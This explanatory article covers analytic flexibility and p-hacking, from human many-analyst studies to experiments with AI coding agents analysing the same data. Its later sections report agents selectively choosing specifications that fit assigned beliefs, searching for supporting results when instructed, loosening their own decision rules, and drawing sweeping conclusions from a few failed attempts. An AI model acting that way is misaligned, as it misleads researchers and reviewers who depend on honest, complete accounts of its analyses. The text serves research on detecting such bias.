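One example is a 2013 study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy in *Psychological Science*, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in their menstrual cycle. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 college students.

Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a result for only one color would also have fit their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle and compared it with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy found the pattern in both samples, but a pattern among only the students or only the older women would also have been easy to explain.

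Three options for color, two for the comparison days and three for the sample already allow 18 analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%. The true chance is lower because the analyses overlap heavily. A researcher also wouldn't necessarily choose the significant one.

Tracy and Beall replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept that Tracy and Beall were not searching for a significant result, but object that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that the data can influence which one a researcher tests.

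When nobody wrote the analysis plan down and similar studies use different rules, Gelman and Loken find it implausible that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data showed. But they can't prove what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data, so they can't calculate the study's real false-positive rate. They acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticize people for analyses they never ran, but they argue that every p-value already depends on what other data could have shown if there were no effect.

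Another reply is that a paper should report what its authors found, even if other data would have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken sympathize, but point out that the researcher must then give up the claim that such a result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. They conclude that the evidence is weaker than it appears, not that the hypothesis is false. The problem matters less when real effects and samples are large and measurements are precise.

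### Simulated error rates and a song by the Beatles

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how far flexibility in analysis can raise the false-positive rate. They generated random data with no real effect, usually for two groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses gave p < 0.05. They estimated each rate from 15,000 simulated samples.

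| Flexibility | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Including gender in the analysis or leaving it out | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

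These figures assume that the researcher reports a significant result whenever any of the analyses produces one. They are therefore upper limits for someone who follows a single path through the same choices. But Simmons and colleagues left out many common choices, such as which participants to exclude. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found that the cutoff for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds.

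Checking results repeatedly during data collection is especially risky. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after adding one more to each group, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data.

Some readers wrongly took this work as a warning against large samples. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open by quoting a 2012 paper that cites their earlier work as a reason to avoid an "unnecessarily large sample". A larger sample doesn't raise the false-positive rate if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

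Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment to show how flexibility can produce a false positive with real data. As they first described it, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles averaged 20.1 years old, against 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). This result must be a false positive, because a song can't change anyone's date of birth.

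That description is true but leaves out a good deal. The experiment had 34 participants, some of whom heard a children's song instead. The researchers analyzed the data after about every ten participants and had not decided when to stop. They also asked ten other questions, including the participants' political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.33).

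Simmons and colleagues propose that authors list every variable and condition, report when and why they stopped collecting data, and also give the results without any adjustments or exclusions. These rules would have exposed the Beatles study. They work less well for the mathematics example, because an author can disclose every measure and test without knowing what they would have done with different data.

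### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

Having many teams analyze the same data shows how far results depend on defensible choices in the analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues in England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the skin tone of the 1,586 players whose photographs were available.

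The teams' estimates, reported as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Their expertise, their earlier beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not readily explain why their results differed. A reader who saw only one team's paper would not know that an equally competent team had reached a different answer.

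This experiment shows that different teams analyze the same dataset differently. Gelman and Loken's argument concerns what one researcher would have done with different data, so the experiment doesn't test it directly. But both problems can arise only when the data allow more than one reasonable analysis. The split between 20 and nine teams overstates the disagreement, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold.

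### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) organized a larger experiment in which teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit, using international survey data.

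In the end, 71 teams with 158 researchers submitted results from 1,253 statistical models. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) gives slightly higher numbers, 161 researchers in 73 teams. It also describes a brain-imaging study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset, and no two teams prepared the images the same way.

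In the immigration experiment, Breznau and colleagues expressed each result as the change in support when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth showed a fall of at least 7.1 points, and another tenth showed a rise of at least 5.2.

Part of this range may exist because researchers tested different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the experiment tested several hypotheses, because the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. Immigration could affect support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science rather than find the best test. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and data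 that seem suitable for testing it.

Before the analysis began, the organizers had asked every researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In 2022 they concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and 31 as moderate. That makes 40 teams with a clear stance, although Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) count 42 in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

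On average, the pro-immigration teams estimated that a one-point increase in immigration raises support by 1.4 points, while the anti-immigration teams estimated that it lowers support by 1.9. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap grew from 3.3 points to 8.5 (p = 0.008). Combinations of five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. One of the five choices was whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals minus departures.

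The data don't show how the teams arrived at these choices. A team might have tried many models and kept the one it liked, or followed a single path that seemed natural. Other participants graded each team's method without seeing its results, and they gave moderate teams the highest average grade. These reviewers may therefore have noticed something unusual in the other teams' designs. Borjas and Breznau caution that an unconventional design isn't necessarily worse.

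Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the link with ideology in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradict the link. The adjustment for disciplines compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category contributes nothing. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include the four teams, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and see no reason to change their conclusions.

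The evidence for an ideological effect is weak as long as it depends on how the researchers group disciplines. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a few classifications can make a large difference. Neither side disputes that the teams reached widely different results from the same data.

### Preregistration

Before seeing any results, a researcher who preregisters a study files a plan for how they will collect and analyze the data, so these choices can't depend on the data. In the mathematics example, a plan to test only the men would have kept the false-positive rate at 5%. A plan to test both groups with a threshold of 0.025 each would have kept it to about 4.9% (1 − 0.975²).

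Preregistration suits fields where researchers can easily collect new data. Gelman and Loken say it would hardly be possible for most of their own projects, because they often analyze public election data they already know well. They also found their most important hypotheses by looking at data, and a strict plan might have kept them from finding those hypotheses.

They suggest that researchers explore one dataset freely and then repeat the study on new data with a preregistered plan. They cite an example in which Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perception task. Before publishing, the three researchers repeated the experiment with a new sample that had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The new result was not significant (p = 0.59). This approach costs more and isn't always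 possible, since economists, for example, can't collect data on additional financial crises.

A preregistered analysis is still just one of the defensible analyses. All 29 teams in the red-card study could have filed their plans in advance and still reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. Preregistration makes the p-value valid for the chosen analysis, but doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have led to a different conclusion.

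Gelman wrote in 2018 that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. He and Loken recommend analyzing all relevant comparisons together, for example with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects for many groups at once and pulls extreme estimates toward the average. This makes a lucky result in one group less striking. They acknowledge that multilevel models can be hard to use and that, when there are few comparisons, the results can depend on the assumptions.

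### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible options for each analysis choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Each combination is called a specification, and a specification curve is a chart of all their results from lowest to highest. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend these methods to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

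For the clothing study, a multiverse analysis would show the results for all 18 combinations of color, days and sample. If the effect appeared only when red and pink were combined and compared with all other days, readers would know how much it depended on those choices.

The result depends on which options the researcher includes. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models of the link between ideology and results and found a significant effect in 88.2% of them, using a threshold of 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of their 84 models, and the other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

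Neither percentage is the probability that the effect exists. The 883 models all use the same teams, so they aren't 883 independent pieces of evidence, and either side could raise its percentage by adding variants of models that support it. A simple count also gives a poor model as much weight as a good one. Someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable before running them, and experts can disagree about this as much as about the original question. Miao and colleagues have since studied this difficulty by having AI agents analyze the immigration data.

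## AI analysts who reach opposite conclusions from the same data

When a human team submits an analysis, other researchers usually can't see what else the team tried or why it changed course. An AI agent can save every analysis it runs, along with its reasons for each. In July 2026, Miao and colleagues used such logs to trace how agents with opposing beliefs reach opposing results from the same data.

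### Four questions and two beliefs about each

The researchers chose four questions on which published studies disagree.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect public support for welfare programs? | About 152,000 survey respondents, 1985–2016 | It weakens support, or it doesn't and may strengthen it |
| Does coffee affect health? | A US health survey of adults, 2013–2023 | Coffee is harmful, or it is beneficial |
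| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high school students | It harms them, or there is no real effect |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a microbiome project | The ratio matters, or it doesn't |

Miao and colleagues assigned each belief to 20 agents, for a total of 160. All ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent ran ten specifications (complete sets of analysis choices), looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

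No prompt told an agent to reach a particular result, and all 160 agents received the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. But besides stating a belief, the prompts for the immigration question told agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible, and every round began with an instruction to recall their perspective. Ten reminders may influence an analyst more than simply holding an opinion would.

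### Results on real and shuffled data

The main results cover the 137 reports that passed a review for major errors. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare programs, and anti-immigration agents tended to report the opposite. For a one-point rise in the immigrant share, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap was 0.028 among human teams that had analyzed the same data, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large.

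The human figure is an imperfect benchmark. Miao and colleagues labeled a team anti-immigration if it strongly expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, whereas Borjas and Breznau classified teams by their views on immigration laws. A researcher can expect this effect and still want more relaxed laws. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute that ideology explains the differences between the human teams.

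The agents differed even more in how certain their results looked. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. Average Z-statistics differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by only 0.6 between the human groups.

To test whether the gap depends on a real effect, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that any remaining link between immigration and welfare support was due to chance. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, and the agents' choices must have produced this gap. The gap in the real data was 2.5 times as large, perhaps because real patterns, such as lasting differences between countries, make the choice of method matter more.

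Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap persisted when Codex with GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Code. It also persisted when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share on a combined measure of welfare support.

### How the gap grows over ten rounds

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. A gap opened once they had seen some results, and it widened steadily over the following rounds. It widened again at the final choice, when agents picked findings closer to their assigned beliefs than their average tenth-round result.

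In the logs, two agents pooled data from all countries in a simple regression and got almost the same small negative estimate, but responded to it differently. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistently negative effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to add country fixed effects. These remove lasting differences between countries, so the analysis compares each country with itself over time.

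Both reactions are defensible, and a reviewer who saw only the plan to add fixed effects would probably approve it. But the second agent questioned the method after getting an unwelcome result, while the first had less reason to question it. Gelman and Loken described human researchers making this kind of choice, but could only guess what those researchers would have done with different data. Researchers can rerun an AI agent on different data and compare its choices.

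Across all the logged analyses, adding country fixed effects made a positive result somewhat less likely, so it didn't reliably help the pro-immigration side. The choice between measuring immigration as a stock (immigrants' share of the population) and as a yearly net flow mattered much more. Using flows multiplied the odds of a positive result by 5.3, while using stocks multiplied them by 0.11. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

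Miao and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the analysis choices alone whether an estimate would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, it would pick the positive one about 92% of the time. An agent that has seen a few rounds of results could learn the same patterns and use them, whether or not it intends to mislead.

### What the reviewers saw

The AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers per report. For 31 of these reports (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

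Both kinds of reviewer read a summary of the chosen specification, including its outcome, sample, control variables and statistical model. The summary didn't include the other 99 specifications. They were instructed to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, and to overlook limitations that any analysis of the same data would share. Another agent had corrected faulty statistical inference before the review, so the pass rates describe the revised analyses.

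The AI reviewer's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). This is weak evidence that the AI recognizes the same errors as the human reviewers, because two judges who each passed 80% of reports at random would agree on 68% of them. The case against relying on final reports is stronger, because human experts passed most analyses on both sides of every question.

These reports are harder to check than a paper with a misattributed number, because every step can be correct. The reported estimate can match the files, and the method can be appropriate. But if the agent's other 99 estimates point in both directions, its evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion in either. Readers need the whole set of results to see this.

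### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value takes the analysis as given and allows only for chance in the data. Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value, which keeps the data the same and varies the analysis. It is the probability that an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

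The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value.

Suppose a paper reports a Z-statistic of 2.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. A critic collects 200 plausible analyses of the same data, and six of them give 2.6 or more. The smaller share is 6/200 = 0.03, and doubling it gives m = 0.06. The result is highly significant, but few of the other analyses gave one as strong. If 80 of the 200 had given 2.6 or more, m would be 0.80 and the result would be typical.

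In practice, human researchers rarely record the analyses they could have reported. The Agentic Bootstrap generates such analyses with agents:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents take on each role, analyze the data and log every specification they run.
3. Other agents correct these specifications and discard any that still contain a major error.
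4. The researcher compares the published result with the results that remain and calculates its m-value.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications for around $100 in total. Of the 4,392 that passed the review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same data ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who looked only at that interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

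A large m-value doesn't show that a result is correct. If most analysts overlook the same hidden cause, the typical result will be wrong.

### The human analyses compared with the agents'

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses were random draws from the agents' collection, 5% of them, or about 45, would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, or about 121. At a threshold of 0.01, the share was 1.8%, compared with an expected 1%.

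One anti-immigration analysis reported a Z-statistic of −12.2, which is very unlikely to result from chance in the data. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that low or lower.

The excess was larger among significant results. Of the human analyses with a p-value below 0.05, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

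Other explanations are possible. Human teams may prefer methods that agents rarely use, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that didn't appear among the agents' analyses. A human analysis that underestimates its standard error will also have an extreme Z-statistic, while the agents' analyses had gone through a correction step. Engzell pointed out that the data could test several hypotheses, so some extreme results may be correct answers to narrower questions.

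The 897 analyses are also not independent. Each team contributed about 21 on average, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess. The 13.5% therefore shows that the human results were more extreme than the agents', but not that the human teams picked them for that reason. A low m-value can't prove selection in a single case either, since 5% of randomly chosen analyses would fall below 0.05.

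### Which analyses count as plausible

The m-value depends on which analyses are compared. Suppose the critic in the example adds 100 analyses that measure immigration by flows, and 24 of them give a Z-statistic of 2.6 or more. The share of analyses at or above 2.6 is now 30/300 = 0.10, and the m-value rises from 0.06 to 0.20, even though the paper and the data are unchanged.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the agents, the assigned beliefs and the prompts. When they rebuilt the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses and disagreed on about 63. If about 121 analyses fell below 0.05 in each version, roughly a quarter of those in one version would not do so in the other.

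Using a new agent also doesn't test the rest of the procedure. The instructions listed seven kinds of choice to vary, such as the outcome, the countries and the control variables, and required 100 specifications per run. An agent may have tried some specifications only to reach 100. Each still counts as much as the analysis the agent thought best, so the collection partly reflects the instructions.

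In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) analyze the immigration data 20 times each, and compared the resulting models with 342 models by human teams. They measured the similarity of each pair of models by dividing the number of choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median similarity was about 0.45 between two human models, 0.45 between a Codex model and a human one, and only 0.38 between a Claude Code model and a human one.

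Claude Code's main analysis usually included stocks and flows together, which none of the 342 models built by human analysts did. Codex may therefore be a better substitute for human analysts on this question. However, Miao and colleagues built their main collection with Claude Code, using a different AI model.

### Spread without assigned beliefs

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a belief. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs with four language models from 2025, two versions of Claude and two of the open-weight model Qwen3. Some agents received a neutral description of the hypothesis, and others received one of four slanted versions.

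The agents worked on three questions. The first was the red-card question that Silberzahn and colleagues had given to 29 human teams. The second, based on an experiment, was whether AI help makes programmers slower. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold political positions that match their stated ideology more closely. The researchers specified in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely because they had answered different questions.

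An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 67% of them. Among the runs on television news that passed, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive. The p-values varied widely under every description of the hypothesis, including the neutral one. Bertran and colleagues attribute the spread to ordinary choices such as the number of control variables, the type of regression and how agents combined survey years.

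More precise instructions can reduce the disagreement. When the researchers gave agents one human team's documented method for the red-card data, their estimates clustered around that team's result. The details the team had left out didn't change the conclusion. This was only one team's method, but the same test could show whether other published results depend on unreported choices.

A reviewer of thousands of agent analyses has to know where they differ. A common approach is to draw up a list of choices and classify each analysis by it, but agents can make choices that aren't on the list. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, note that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the runs of Bertran and colleagues didn't fit the list used to classify them. (They also credit Bertran and colleagues with an 86% pass rate, but that figure comes from the study by Miao and colleagues.)

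ForkSCOPE builds its list from the code instead. A language model extracts every concrete decision from an agent's program, along with the relevant lines of code and any explanation in the report. It then gives the same decision the same label across programs and groups alternative decisions into a "fork". In the red-card data, for example, one agent might average the two raters' scores for skin tone while another uses only players on whom the raters agree. A person settles unclear groupings.

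The tool also marks decisions that appear in the code but not in the report. Its viewer hides how an individual option would change the estimate so that reviewers judge the option on its merits. The tool from Balaji and colleagues shows the range of choices, but someone still has to decide which are reasonable.

### Stated beliefs and explicit instructions

The evidence that a belief alone changes an agent's results is weaker than the evidence that agents disagree. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible, and this made only a modest difference. Telling agents to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. Depending on the dataset, agents given the strongest such instruction supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

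Many of these agents openly searched for a favorable result, and the auditor often detected this. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction and 23% of the neutral runs. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the instruction but didn't remove it.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt on the immigration data. One version told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that they favored tougher immigration laws. Another told them to try different defensible approaches and choose the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

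| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The stated belief barely changed each agent's average estimate. Even the instruction to select supporting results had little effect on the estimates as a whole. Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its estimates did. In its runs, the average share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

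Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. Under such a rule, the data might count as supporting the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule, compared with eight of the 20 plans written under the instruction.

Their own counts suggest that missing rules explain only a small part of the change. None of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis in the neutral condition, but at least six of the eight such runs did under the instruction. The number of conclusions citing a rule from the plan also fell from ten to two. Claude Code therefore seems to have disregarded or loosened its rules more than it left them out.

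A reader can catch this kind of error by comparing the conclusion with the full table of estimates. This is much harder with the reports Miao and colleagues collected, because each report presents only one estimate, and that estimate supports the report's conclusion.

The two experiments conflict on whether a belief changes the estimates, but they differ in several ways that could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration belief with no stated belief, and most of the significant estimates were already negative when no belief was stated. They also averaged all the estimates in a run, which would miss any bias in choosing a single main finding. Unlike the agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, theirs weren't reminded of their belief in each of ten rounds. Repeating the experiment by Miao and colleagues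 without the reminders would help show which difference matters.

According to Miao and colleagues, a study of Claude Code and Codex by Samuel Asher and colleagues also found only modest shifts unless a prompt explicitly pushed the agents toward p-hacking. There is therefore stronger evidence that explicit instructions can distort an analysis than that a belief alone can. But the results on shuffled data show that, under some conditions, agents can drift toward a belief they were not told to confirm.

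### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can try different prompts on an existing language model until one gives the desired result, then report only that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to a procedure before the model that will carry it out exists.

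A researcher first develops the prompts and settings on current models, then files the complete procedure and the rules for which future models qualify. The researcher runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterward. For the models in the study, the median wait would have been about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on models that label data, not on agents that choose analyses. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day did not actually tend to be lower.

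The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same combination worked on the next model.

| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
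| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also preregistered their own test. Six of seven combinations that had worked on the last model before the preregistration failed on the first model released after it.

The food-diary result mostly reflects luck that did not carry over to the next model. A model guessing at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. About a quarter of the valid scores in this task reached that threshold, and 27% of the hacks worked again on the next model. A combination that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work again. The threshold was also below the 59% that Thomas and colleagues set for statistical significance.

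Hacks transferred between models more often in the peer-review task. Only about 12% of all valid scores counted as hacks, but 26% of those hacks worked again on the next model. Some prompts evidently mislead more than one model, and waiting for the next release protects less against them.

Thomas and colleagues recommend their protocol for automated research pipelines too, claiming that these systems frequently p-hack without human direction. They cite the controlled tests by Luo and colleagues and the study by Asher and colleagues. The claim is too strong, because Luo and colleagues found a clear preference for high test scores but no consistent misuse of metrics, and Miao and colleagues describe Asher and colleagues' results quite differently.

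For agents that analyze data, the protocol would prevent a researcher from rewriting the prompt until an agent gives the desired answer. It would do less against a bias that different models share. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each produced different results when assigned opposing beliefs about immigration, so a prompt that assigns a belief could well influence the next model too. The new agent would still choose its analyses after seeing the data. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact prompts and report the results of many analyses, which would help readers detect both problems.

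## Sound engineering and unsupported general claims

Publishing every analysis makes it harder to present a lucky result as a typical one. But an agent can report all its results accurately and still draw a conclusion that goes far beyond them. Two evaluations from mid-2026 found this error in the work of capable agents. In one, an agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind would help. In the other, agents found measurements that worked, then explained them with physics that their own data contradicted.

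### Two unpublished research questions

In a paper dated August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues describe their shadow evaluations, which used two studies that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or know them from training. One study, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behavior. The other, by a team led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable.

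The researchers wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, GPU credits, a cloud computer and access to the open web. It ran in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different developers, and could delegate work to subagents. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug that crashed OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite of the papers.

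David Africa, an author of the Personas paper, and Nguyen then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

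### The TabPFN run

A prior-fitted network (PFN), such as TabPFN, takes a table of labeled examples and some new rows, and predicts the labels of the new rows without further training. A hospital could give it the records of past patients with known diagnoses and use it to predict the diagnoses of new patients. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy can fall without warning, and the hospital may not learn the true diagnoses until much later.

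The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when this happens. The detector gets a labeled reference batch, an unlabeled new batch and full access to the model's internals. It should ignore harmless changes, such as a column changing units. The research question also required an approach that relies on something specific to PFNs and works less well, or not at all, on other kinds of models.

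The agent looked for warning signals inside the network, such as how much attention the network pays to each labeled example. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Its instructions reserved 48 hours for exploration, although a subagent could approve ending it earlier. The agent used real datasets but created the changes in them artificially, except in a final set of experiments that used data that had changed in the real world.

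Nguyen's review summarizes three claims in the resulting paper:

1. No detector can notice concept shift, in which the rows look the same as before but their correct labels have changed.
2. For covariate shift, in which the rows themselves change, signals from inside a PFN offer no advantage over methods that work with any model.
3. A simple test based on the model's predictions beats two established detectors, Detectron and D3M.

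Nguyen called the reasoning behind the claim about internal signals a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tried a few signals without success and inferred that no useful signal exists. He wrote that these signals don't work in his own experience either. The experimental results may therefore be correct, but they don't support a conclusion about every possible signal.

The claim that the agent's test beats other detectors has ordinary weaknesses. On artificial shifts, the test had an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the probability that the test gives a higher alarm score to a harmful batch than to a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. On real shifts, the AUROC fell to 0.60, and the paper didn't compare the test with Detectron or D3M on those shifts. The agent also wrote its own version of D3M, although the original code is public, so flaws in that version might explain part of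 the test's advantage. Nguyen judged that the test repeats earlier published work. He also couldn't tell which version of the test the agent had used, because the main text and an appendix describe different ones.

### What six failures can establish

A claim that something is impossible can be sound if an argument covers every case. Under pure concept shift, the new rows look just like the old ones, but their relationship to the labels has changed. For example, the same symptoms may now usually indicate a different disease. A detector that uses only unlabeled rows receives the same kind of input whether or not this has happened, so no such detector, existing or future, can detect the shift.

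The claim about internal signals has no such argument behind it. With covariate shift the rows do change, and a detector could in principle use this. The only evidence for the claim is the failed attempts, and six failures are weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten of the signals an engineer might design would work. The probability that six independent attempts would all fail is then 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each experiment is small enough to miss a working signal half the time, the probability rises to 0.95⁶, or 74%. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents did reject reasonable hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and weak tests.

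In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) have since published their own answer to the question, a detector called CALD. It retrains the decoder, the part of the network that produces the final predictions, to contradict the network's original predictions for the new batch while still labeling a set of reference rows correctly. Doing both is hard when the new rows resemble the reference rows, so errors on the reference rows increase. If the new rows are very different, the decoder can do both, so a low error on the reference rows triggers the alarm.

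On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat earlier detectors at catching harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms over harmless ones. This is evidence against the agent's general claim, because CALD relies on access to the network's internals. The evidence isn't independent, since Nguyen and colleagues include the person who graded the agent's paper.

### The Personas run

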